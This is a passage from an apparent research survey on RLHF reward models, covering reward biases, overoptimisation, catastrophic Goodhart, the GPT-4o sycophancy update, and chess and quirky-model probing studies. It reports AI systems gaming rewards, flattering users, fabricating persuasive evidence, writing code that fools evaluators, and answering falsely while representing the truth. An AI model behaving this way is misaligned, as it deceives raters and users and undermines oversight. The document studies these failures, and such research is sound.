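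The website's users weren't the people whose preferences had trained the models, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. Much of the disagreement could therefore be a difference between two groups of people, and the low tau is only a rough measure of the prediction gap. But some of the differences are hard to explain this way. "Black people" came about 200th out of more than 7,000 items in the human ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. Christian and colleagues suggest that such terms appear mostly in the rejected answers in training data about harmful text, so models learn to give the term itself a low score. If so, this is the same problem as with jargon, but with a worse result, because the mention of a group would have become a sign of a bad answer even if the raters were right to reject each of those answers.

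Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. This held in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, but in only two when it asked for the best. Raters have no obvious reason to prefer a word for being common, but the models had already learned which words are common from training on ordinary text.

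One-word answers are unlike most of what a reward model scores, so these results are a poor guide to its accuracy on normal answers. The results are more useful for finding out what determines the score where the human ratings give little guidance.

### What the ratings leave in place

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which Simplicia would expect to have a concept of helpfulness already. But different pretrained models may generalize differently from the same ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by following up the contrast between "love" and "freedom".

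One study used lists from psychology of words about "agency", such as success and ability, and "communion", such as love and family. Across 54 versions of a question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing instead of the best. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

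The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words before anyone had turned them into reward models. To search for other contrasts, the researchers used a result from the mathematics of RLHF. If training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible model gives an answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model. Solving for the reward gives

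r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant.

Given any two language models as π₀ and π, the formula gives the reward that would turn the first into the second. The researchers used a Gemma model as π₀ and a Llama model as π, and weighted each word by how likely the two models were to produce it, so that words neither would ever produce didn't dominate the ranking. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that they tried, and the difference generally grew with model size.

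The most direct evidence comes from reward models the researchers trained themselves, starting from one Gemma and one Llama model. They used the same preferences and settings for both and tracked the rankings during training. The difference between the two models' rankings was largest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. More data reduced the difference, and with about 100,000 preference pairs it had mostly gone, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Two reward models from another team kept a large difference after more than 600,000 pairs, perhaps because their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to write text.

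So a reward model's scores can depend on what its starting model had already learned, not just on the quality of the answer or the raters' opinion of it. People disagree about whether love or freedom is greater, so neither model is wrong here. The result matters more for questions that the ratings don't settle, where one starting model would lead to the correct answer and another would not. It also complicates the choice between concept and proxy, because when the ratings favour neither, the outcome can depend on what the network learned earlier.

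### Looking for the rating inside the network

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues searched language models' activations for the feedback the models had been trained on. In one experiment they knew the exact reward. Ten people had rated each word in a list from very negative to very positive, and the reward for a text was the sum of its words' average ratings, scaled down and kept within limits. The experiment therefore avoided both the rater gap and the prediction gap, and tested how accurately a language model represents a reward it was trained on.

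For three small models trained with this reward, the researchers measured how far the activations moved when they replaced a neutral word with a positive or negative one. They trained a probe to predict this distance, counted as negative for negative words, and compared its predictions with people's ratings of the words. Kendall's tau was between 0.02 and 0.09, so the probe put at most about 55% of word pairs in the right order. It predicted a negative value for "precious", which people had rated 2.7 on a scale with a maximum of 4.

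The probe did get the sign right for 76% to 92% of words. In two other experiments, with models trained on preferences for helpful or for toxic answers, probes distinguished positive from negative examples at least 99.8% of the time. But another language model had written those examples to be clearly good or bad, and the test used no human ratings. The scores show that the activations differ between the two kinds of text, but they may have differed before the models received any feedback. To attribute this difference to the feedback, a researcher would need to run the same test on the models before that training.

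Marks and colleagues also switched off features that GPT-4 had identified as related to the reward. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. This is slight evidence that the models use those features, compared with the evidence from editing Othello-GPT's board. The low tau may also be due more to a weak probe than to a crude representation, as was the case when the first linear probes failed on Othello.

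### Labels from the model's own judgements

The best evidence that a pretrained model already contains something close to the intended concept comes from an experiment that used no ratings at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples by looking for labels that fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximisation or ICM, looks for the labels with the highest value of

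U = α × Σ log P(label of example i, given all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

The sum is large when the model can predict each label from the others, as it could if all the labels followed one concept the model had learned. Counting contradictions rules out labelling everything "true", since two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right. The program starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

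The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on these labels and tested it on new examples.

| Task | What counts as correct | ICM's labels | Correct labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | The official solution, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet checking the steps | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | The benchmark's answer key | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
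| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | The majority of four raters | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | The authors' own information | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

On the Alpaca task, the labels the model produced with ICM predicted the majority vote of four raters better than a model trained on human labels did. Each of those human labels came from one person, so ICM's labels were an improvement because they avoided some of the individual raters' mistakes. But if all the raters favor confident answers too much, the majority will too, and a test that measures agreement with raters can't detect this.

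The blog task comes closer to measuring the rater gap because the correct answer doesn't depend on what raters think. Five people who tried a sample of the test were right only 60% of the time. The model reached almost 80% without correct labels, so it had evidently learned something in pretraining that these people couldn't supply.

TruthfulQA is perhaps the most relevant task, because its questions concern common misconceptions. Web text contains many of these, and labels that followed "what people tend to believe" could also be easy to predict from one another. Evidently, most labels followed the truth instead. But the benchmark dates from 2021, so its answers may have been in the model's pretraining text. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this because the Llama models' training text isn't available. They think other results make it less worrying, including one with data that was certainly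 not in the pretraining text.

In that experiment, the researchers trained two assistants, one with a reward model trained from Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained network using a version of ICM, and the other with a reward model based on Anthropic's usual human labels. The two scored about equally on average, though the assistant that used no human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic had used for Claude 4 Opus, so they show only that this judge rates the two assistants' answers similarly. They don't show whether the judge favours jargon or vagueness.

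Unlike *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ICM uses no teacher. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why this can work. It treats the pretrained model as a measure of simplicity, so that the most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description under that model. The method can therefore work only to the extent that the labels with the shortest description match what people want the model to learn.

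### When something is more salient than the truth

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method, ICM, fail. They compared pairs of poems and defined the better one as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems involves the sun. This is a limitation for people who want to teach a model an unusual preference, but an advantage when the preference is a rater's quirk that the model shouldn't learn.

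The failure is more serious when the model can find a different concept more easily than the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that use no labels for the task itself. The paper didn't test any fine-tuning, and it replaced ICM, which takes a lot of compute, with a procedure that takes less. In that procedure, the model repeatedly labels examples using its own previous labels as a guide. Earlier work had found the resulting labels about as accurate as ICM's.

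In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. This fits the researchers' explanation that the methods follow whatever stands out most to the model, and that someone's approval stands out more than punctuation.

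Another test used public statements labelled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, the verdicts from almost every method still matched political leaning better than accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics.

Training on a small number of correctly labelled examples from an easy task sometimes helped. The researchers tried to detect malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the available training examples were safe. No method trained on those examples ranked a safe command sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained only on simple labelled statements comparing numbers did so 87% of the time on a model with 70 billion weights, but only 67% of the time on one with 8 billion.

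These failures limit what we can conclude from the success on TruthfulQA, where the truth seems to have stood out more than the misconceptions. Where a popular mistake stands out more, a method based on the model's own consistency could give the same wrong answer as mistaken raters, and nobody would notice the error without an answer key.

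## What happens when a model is trained to raise its ratings?

RLHF searches for answers that a reward model scores highly, and some of those answers are bad. *RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024) illustrates the problem with Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players, learned by playing games and maximising its wins. Karpathy imagined training it on human feedback instead. People would say which of two board positions they liked better. A reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the program would learn to play moves that led to high-scoring positions.

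Karpathy gave two reasons why this would not produce a strong player. People can misjudge who is winning, which is the rater gap. He thought the prediction gap would be much worse, because the program would quickly find positions unlike any that people had compared, to which the reward model happened to give very high scores. He wrote that chatbots have the same problem. After too much training, a model may answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the", which for some reason gets a very high score from the reward model. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples, but the language model then finds others, so they stop training it after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

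He still considered RLHF useful on balance, partly because people can pick a good poem about paperclips more easily than they can write one. He also called the reward for winning at Go "impossible to game". The result of a finished game can't be gamed, but KataGo learned from such results and still misjudged the rings of stones its attackers built.

### Summaries that people liked less and less

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had measured the effect four years earlier in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. A moderate amount of this training worked well. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated the authors.

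The researchers also varied the KL penalty, the deduction for moving away from the starting model, to see what happens when training goes further. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved a little. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores for the summaries kept rising, but people's preference for them rose and then fell.

A model heavily optimised against the reward model summarised a post about a broken fridge with the words "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", then added three question marks, some swearing and "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, flatmates and unemployment followed almost the same template. Optimising for ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, also eventually made summaries worse. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model, so the reward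 model was at least a better proxy than ROUGE, which it replaced.

The labellers disliked these summaries, so the fault lay in the reward model's predictions. The experiment could not have revealed a fault in the labellers because, as Wentworth pointed out, it treats human preference as the measure of quality. If a model had learned to write fluent summaries with errors that nobody noticed, the curve would have kept rising.

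### How far before the gains disappear?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, which made it practical to take many more measurements. They treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

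They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The first term describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than the starting model's. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gains fall to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With either method, optimising past the point where the gains reach zero makes the answers worse than the starting model's.

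For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it still held. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation did less damage. More training data also helped, though a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data.

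Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

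Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. The larger one wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also similar, which suggests that it didn't exploit the proxy faster. Simplicia cites this result as a reason to doubt that more capable models will exploit their ratings more.

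It is weak evidence for that, because the experiment tested only two model sizes and Gao and colleagues thought both models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could, which matters more now that some models reason about their graders. The gold model also made no mistakes, by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since a real rater's choice can differ from what the rater wants. Wentworth worries that larger models will exploit those differences, which were absent from this experiment.

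### What the KL penalty prevents

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty keeps the model's answers varied and close to the kind the reward model saw in training. Optimists about language models hope that it also keeps the model using human concepts. The starting model learned from text written by people, so an answer to which it assigns high probability is roughly one that a person might have written. A model that stays close to it should therefore have little chance to discover alien ways of scoring well.

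People write flattery, propaganda and confident nonsense, so a model can mislead its raters with text that resembles ordinary human writing.

A penalty that reliably prevents gibberish can still allow a model to flatter everyone, because flattery may require only a small change from the starting model. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in a share p of its answers, and training produces a model that always flatters but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence between them is ln(1/p). If the starting model flattered once in 20 answers, that comes to 3 nats, about half the divergence produced by choosing the best of 1,000 answers. The overoptimised summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published came from a model with a divergence of about 250 nats, or more than 5 nats for every token of a short summary. The divergence was so large because the starting model would almost never have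 written "pls halp" in that way.

Gao and colleagues found that, even against ordinary overoptimisation, the penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It only made the model stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have done. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. They also warned against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise, because a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while barely increasing the divergence.

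### True value plus error

A commenter on Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue argued that optimising a rating U = V + X can raise the true value V if the error X is independent of V and not too extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended this argument to training with a KL penalty.

With U as the reward, the best model's probability for each answer is again the starting model's probability times e^(U/β), rescaled. This β is the strength of the penalty, and has nothing to do with the β in the formulas by Gao and colleagues. Since U is a sum, the factor splits into e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the part with X cancels out of the average true value, leaving

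average V after training = E[V e^(V/β)] / E[e^(V/β)],

where E is the average over the starting model's answers. The error has disappeared from the formula. Training on the flawed score gives the same average true value as training on the true value itself, and a weaker penalty raises it further.

The cancellation works only if the average of e^(X/β) is finite, which requires the probability of an error to fall very quickly as its size grows. Errors that follow a bell curve meet this condition and are called light-tailed. When errors are heavy-tailed, extreme ones are common enough to dominate the average. Suppose one answer in a trillion has an error of a million points in its favour, and training raises its probability to one in a thousand. The average score rises by 1,000 points, while the model's KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02 nats. The other 999 answers in every thousand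 are unchanged, so the average true value hardly changes. If the errors followed a bell curve, a one-in-a-trillion error would be only about seven standard deviations, and the same shift would raise the average score by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some models can score arbitrarily high while being no better than the starting model, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Their measurements suggest that errors in existing reward models are light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

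Independence is the harder assumption to accept. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post on the same idea, explains that others had already studied conflicting goals, and that it is more surprising for optimisation to fail when the errors are unrelated to the value. This is reasonable in theoretical work, but the assumption limits how far the reassuring half of the result applies to real ratings.

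The overoptimised summaries suggest that real errors are not independent of an answer's value. If they were, choosing answers by the sum of value and error could not lower the average value, yet people found those summaries much worse. Gao and colleagues made a similar point about their own results. If value and error were independent and both followed bell curves, a fixed share of every gain in the proxy score would be real (half, if the two varied equally), and the gold score would never fall. It did fall, and they think the main reason is that the proxies failed on answers unlike those they were trained on.

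### More convincing, but no more correct

The best-known early case of a trained system fooling its raters comes from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues. People judged from video whether a robot hand was grasping a ball. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. A reward model that predicted these people's ratings perfectly would have given this behavior a high reward.

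A milder example involving language models came a little later. Stiennon and colleagues describe a summarisation project before theirs in which the labellers thought the model's summaries were good but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. The labellers had liked summaries that copied sentences from the original. In both cases, someone noticed the problem because they had a better view than the raters or a different standard.

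In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre described how training could make such errors harder to notice. Raters penalise the misleading answers they catch and reward those they miss, so the misleading answers that remain become more sophisticated over time. He also saw reason for hope, because raters reward a good deal of truly good work too, and the model should learn from some of it.

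Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human raters and an independent answer key. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Each model had about 7 billion weights, and the researchers compared its work before and after RLHF.

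The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of the same task, and the other on judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for those, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

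Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers checked these judgments against answers that other people had agreed on without a time limit and, for the programs, against the benchmark's full set of tests, about 34 per problem.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
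|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase there comes from its wrong answers becoming more convincing, not from a change in which problems it solved. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after RLHF.

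Several checks support this reading. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the models solved more problems and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the effect. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, which suggests they had not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after RLHF.

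Before RLHF, the models already made up evidence for wrong answers, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the made-up evidence was more persuasive and the arguments were more consistent. This fits the objection to relying on the KL penalty, since the starting model already made up evidence and training only had to make it more convincing. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

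The raters had three minutes to check passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people could not even read in that time. The reward for programs was also deliberately crude. A model that has learned to write programs that pass two simple tests will tend to write programs that pass other simple tests, even if it has no representation of an evaluator. The results therefore show that outputs drifted towards what raters approve, but not whether the model represents the raters at all.

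Unlike Stiennon and colleagues, Wen, Zhong and colleagues could detect a gap between approval and correctness, because their answer key didn't depend on the raters who judged the models. Measured by approval alone, all three experiments would have looked like successes.

They also tried a probe from earlier work. In a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, the probe had distinguished flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, but on their own models it did little better than guessing. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may miss persuasive errors that arise in ordinary training.

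### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers. We can't tell from this episode how much the clicks contributed, because several things changed at once.

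OpenAI explained that it released the update because its usual tests looked good and users who tried the new model in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial measured roughly what the new reward measured, so it could not have caught a model that had become better at pleasing people. The testers had no answer key either, but they judged the model's behaviour as a whole instead of clicking on answers they enjoyed.

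*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that leading chatbots endorsed users' actions considerably more often than other people did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, although those answers left them less willing to mend a quarrel. Training on ratings like these would reward answers that harm the raters. Using chatbots as judges might not help, since the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering answers more often than people did.

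### Asking for new feedback along the way

Developers can fight overoptimisation by collecting new ratings as the model changes, so that the reward model learns about the answers the language model has started to write. The formula from Gao and colleagues gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose a model travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. Each stage adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, and the total is

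d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh ratings therefore add βd log k compared with doing everything in one stage. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add together, which nobody had tested.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried a version of this with written comments as feedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for alignment research. In each case, a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and a copy of the small model was the everyday grader. The small model trained against this grader for a while, then the expert assessed some of its new work, and the grader learned from those assessments before training resumed.

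The researchers measured success as a share of the improvement the models achieved when trained directly on the expert's scores. Without updates to the grader, the story writer achieved 8% of that improvement and the planner 39%, even though they stopped each run near its best point. Putting the expert's guidance into the grader's instructions raised the story writer's share to about 35% but did not improve the planner's.

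Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's full assessments worked much better. The story writer achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training needed, and the full improvement with 3 times fewer. The planner achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer.

The expert's comments seem to have mattered more than the scores. A grader trained only to predict the scores became unreliable within 200 training steps after every update. Graders trained only on the comments did as well as those that also received the scores. A likely reason is that a comment can explain what the expert was responding to, which is unclear from a score alone, as it was with the ratings of answers containing jargon.

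This is a promising remedy for the prediction gap, but the study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and a language model's comments may be more consistent than a human expert's. The study also doesn't measure the rater gap, because it treats the expert's score as the truth. If the expert makes a systematic mistake, the grader will learn it from the expert's comments, and the result will count as progress on the expert's scores. Even training directly on those scores eventually made the outputs too similar, and the researchers had to decide by hand when to stop.

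## If a model holds the intended concept, does that concept steer what it does?

Wentworth and the optimists both expect a capable language model to hold concepts such as happiness and truth, but they disagree about whether those concepts direct its behaviour after training on ratings. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth compares a concept inside a model to a pointer in a computer program, which other parts can refer to. One process might use the concept to draw conclusions and another might match it to a human word, while the process that plans the model's actions aims at something else.

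Chess seemed to provide an example in 2023, when chat models played much worse than a closely related model that appeared to have learned the game well.

### A strong chess player and its weaker relatives

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that continues a text instead of replying in a chat. Slatton (2023) reported the same day that it played chess at about 1800 Elo. He had earlier failed completely to get GPT-4 to play at about 1000 Elo. He guessed that only the chat models, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, were bad at chess. If he was right, training on ratings had either erased the skill or left it intact but unused when the models chose moves.

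*Debunking the Chessboard* tested the claim in 878 games with four OpenAI models, mostly against weakened versions of Stockfish rated about 1300 to 2000. The table gives the results against Stockfish. An illegal move counts as a loss in the ratings.

| Model | Type | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Continues text | 16% of 439 | 1696 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 32% of 94 | 1305 |
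| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 93% of 30 | – |
| text-davinci-003 | Continues text | 98% of 52 | – |

By the Elo formula, the instruct model should score about 90% against GPT-4. GPT-4's rating is very uncertain because it scored only 4.5 points in 94 games, but the gap between the two ratings is too large to be due to chance.

The 16% in the first row makes the instruct model look less reliable than it was. In 53 of its 70 failures, it wrote all or part of "1-0", the notation for a win by White, when a move was due. It was nearly always playing Black in these games, and Black was clearly losing in 44 of the 48 positions checked with Stockfish, so the model was probably predicting a resignation. Fewer than 2% of the instruct model's games contained an illegal move, whereas nearly all of GPT-4's failures were illegal moves.

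*Debunking the Chessboard* calls these results the first solid evidence that training for chat makes GPT models worse at a well-defined problem. But text-davinci-003, which is also not a chat model, could hardly finish a game, so being a text-continuing model was not enough to play well.

The four models may also have seen different numbers of chess games in pretraining, and OpenAI has not published what they were trained on. The number of games could matter a great deal. Karvonen points out that his far smaller network came within about 300 Elo points of the instruct model after training on a few million games.

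It isn't clear whether the instruct model, the strongest player in the table, was trained on human ratings. Slatton called it a "pure completion model", but Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, describes it as instruction-tuned, meaning that OpenAI had trained it to follow people's instructions. For InstructGPT, that training included RLHF, and it may have for this model too.

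### How much of the gap comes from the prompt?

The models in *Debunking the Chessboard* also received different prompts. The instruct model continued a game record with a header for a world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. The chat models were told to play like a top grandmaster, then received the moves as separate messages. When they received the game record instead, they tended to write explanations.

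*Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* measured how much the prompt affects one chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo. It took random points in existing games and asked for the next move. The model's move was illegal about 5% of the time with the best prompt and more than 25% of the time with the worst. Repeating the task at the end of the prompt helped a lot, while adding examples of correctly written moves hurt. The instruct model, with a game record as its only prompt, made illegal moves just 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

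Better prompts removed most of the chat model's illegal moves, but it was still at least 20 times as likely as the instruct model to make one. With the best prompts, Stockfish's evaluations did not clearly show that the chat model's legal moves were worse than the instruct model's. This comparison somewhat favors the chat model because it includes only positions in which none of the compared versions made an illegal move, and those positions tend to be easier.

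The same study then fine-tuned the chat model on the best of several chess moves it proposed, separately for each prompt. This removed most of the large differences in play between the prompts that gave the whole game on one line. The prompts that gave each move as a separate message led to clearly worse play, even though the games were the same. None of the fine-tuned versions made legal moves as reliably as the instruct model. The study concludes that either the chat format or the chat training was harming the model's chess, but could not determine which.

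Commenters objected to the study's title because they thought more examples or more thorough fine-tuning might have closed the gap. They suspected that OpenAI's service used only a light form of fine-tuning. The objection is fair, but the result still shows that a model can have a skill and not use it fully when the same information comes in a slightly different form.

The blogger Dynomight compared more models in 2024. *Rauno's Shortform* summarises the first round, in which 13 models played Stockfish at its weakest setting. The instruct model did far better than all the others. In other companies' model families, the chat-trained versions trailed the versions without chat training by much less. One commenter noted that the versions without chat training had been given instructions, which they follow poorly, when a game record to continue would have suited them better.

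In the second round, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as the instruct model. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that the two most helpful changes were including three examples of positions with valid replies and having the model write out all the earlier moves before adding a new one. Repeating the moves makes the end of the chat message resemble a game record, which is probably the form most of the chess in the model's training data took.

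*LLM CHESS* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o without such help in 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. GPT-4o lost none of them through a failure to follow instructions, but 90% ended in draws. Although the two tests may have used different versions of the model, GPT-4o nearly matched a decent club player with one prompt and mostly failed to beat random moves with another.

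Instruction training doesn't always make a model worse at chess. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B with and without instruction training. The instruction-trained version wrote its moves in the right format more often and scored better on the chess tests.

The prompt therefore explains much of the gap, and differences in pretraining may explain some of the rest. A cleaner test would compare a single OpenAI model just before and just after its training on ratings, using the prompts that suit each version best, but none of these comparisons did that.

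Even if such a test found that ratings had made the model worse, that wouldn't show that the model had begun to aim at ratings. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's raters preferred illegal chess moves. The instruct model wasn't clearly aiming to win either, since it was predicting how a game record continues, including resignations as well as good moves. *Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* found that even the chat model played markedly better when asked to predict a move from a game between strong players than from one between weak players. Its choice of move still depended partly on its estimate of the players' skill, as in Karvonen's network.

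### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

In the chess comparisons, nobody looked inside the chat models to see whether they had a good move available when they played a bad one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models in which they could make this kind of check. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular systematic error when it mentioned Bob.

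The errors followed rules that resemble mistakes a person might make. They used 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, including these:

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if it lies east of the Greenwich meridian |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

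So the model should accept 34 + 25 = 59 when Alice is in the prompt and 34 + 25 = 69 when Bob is. Mallen and colleagues trained eight pretrained models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each set of questions, which made 96 quirky models.

They then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only prompts that mentioned Alice. In those prompts the correct answer and the model's answer were the same, so a probe could learn to read either one, like a chess probe trained on quiet positions. To see which answer the probes had learned to read, they tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob, where the model's answer was wrong.

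The probes' outputs usually still matched the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated PGR with the probe as the student, a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts as the teacher (the floor), and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts as the ceiling. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, they trained the probe only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's difficult ones. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe's score 0.79, which gives a PGR of about 75%.

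A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts reached 0.862 in the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. So the model represented the correct answer while giving Bob's.

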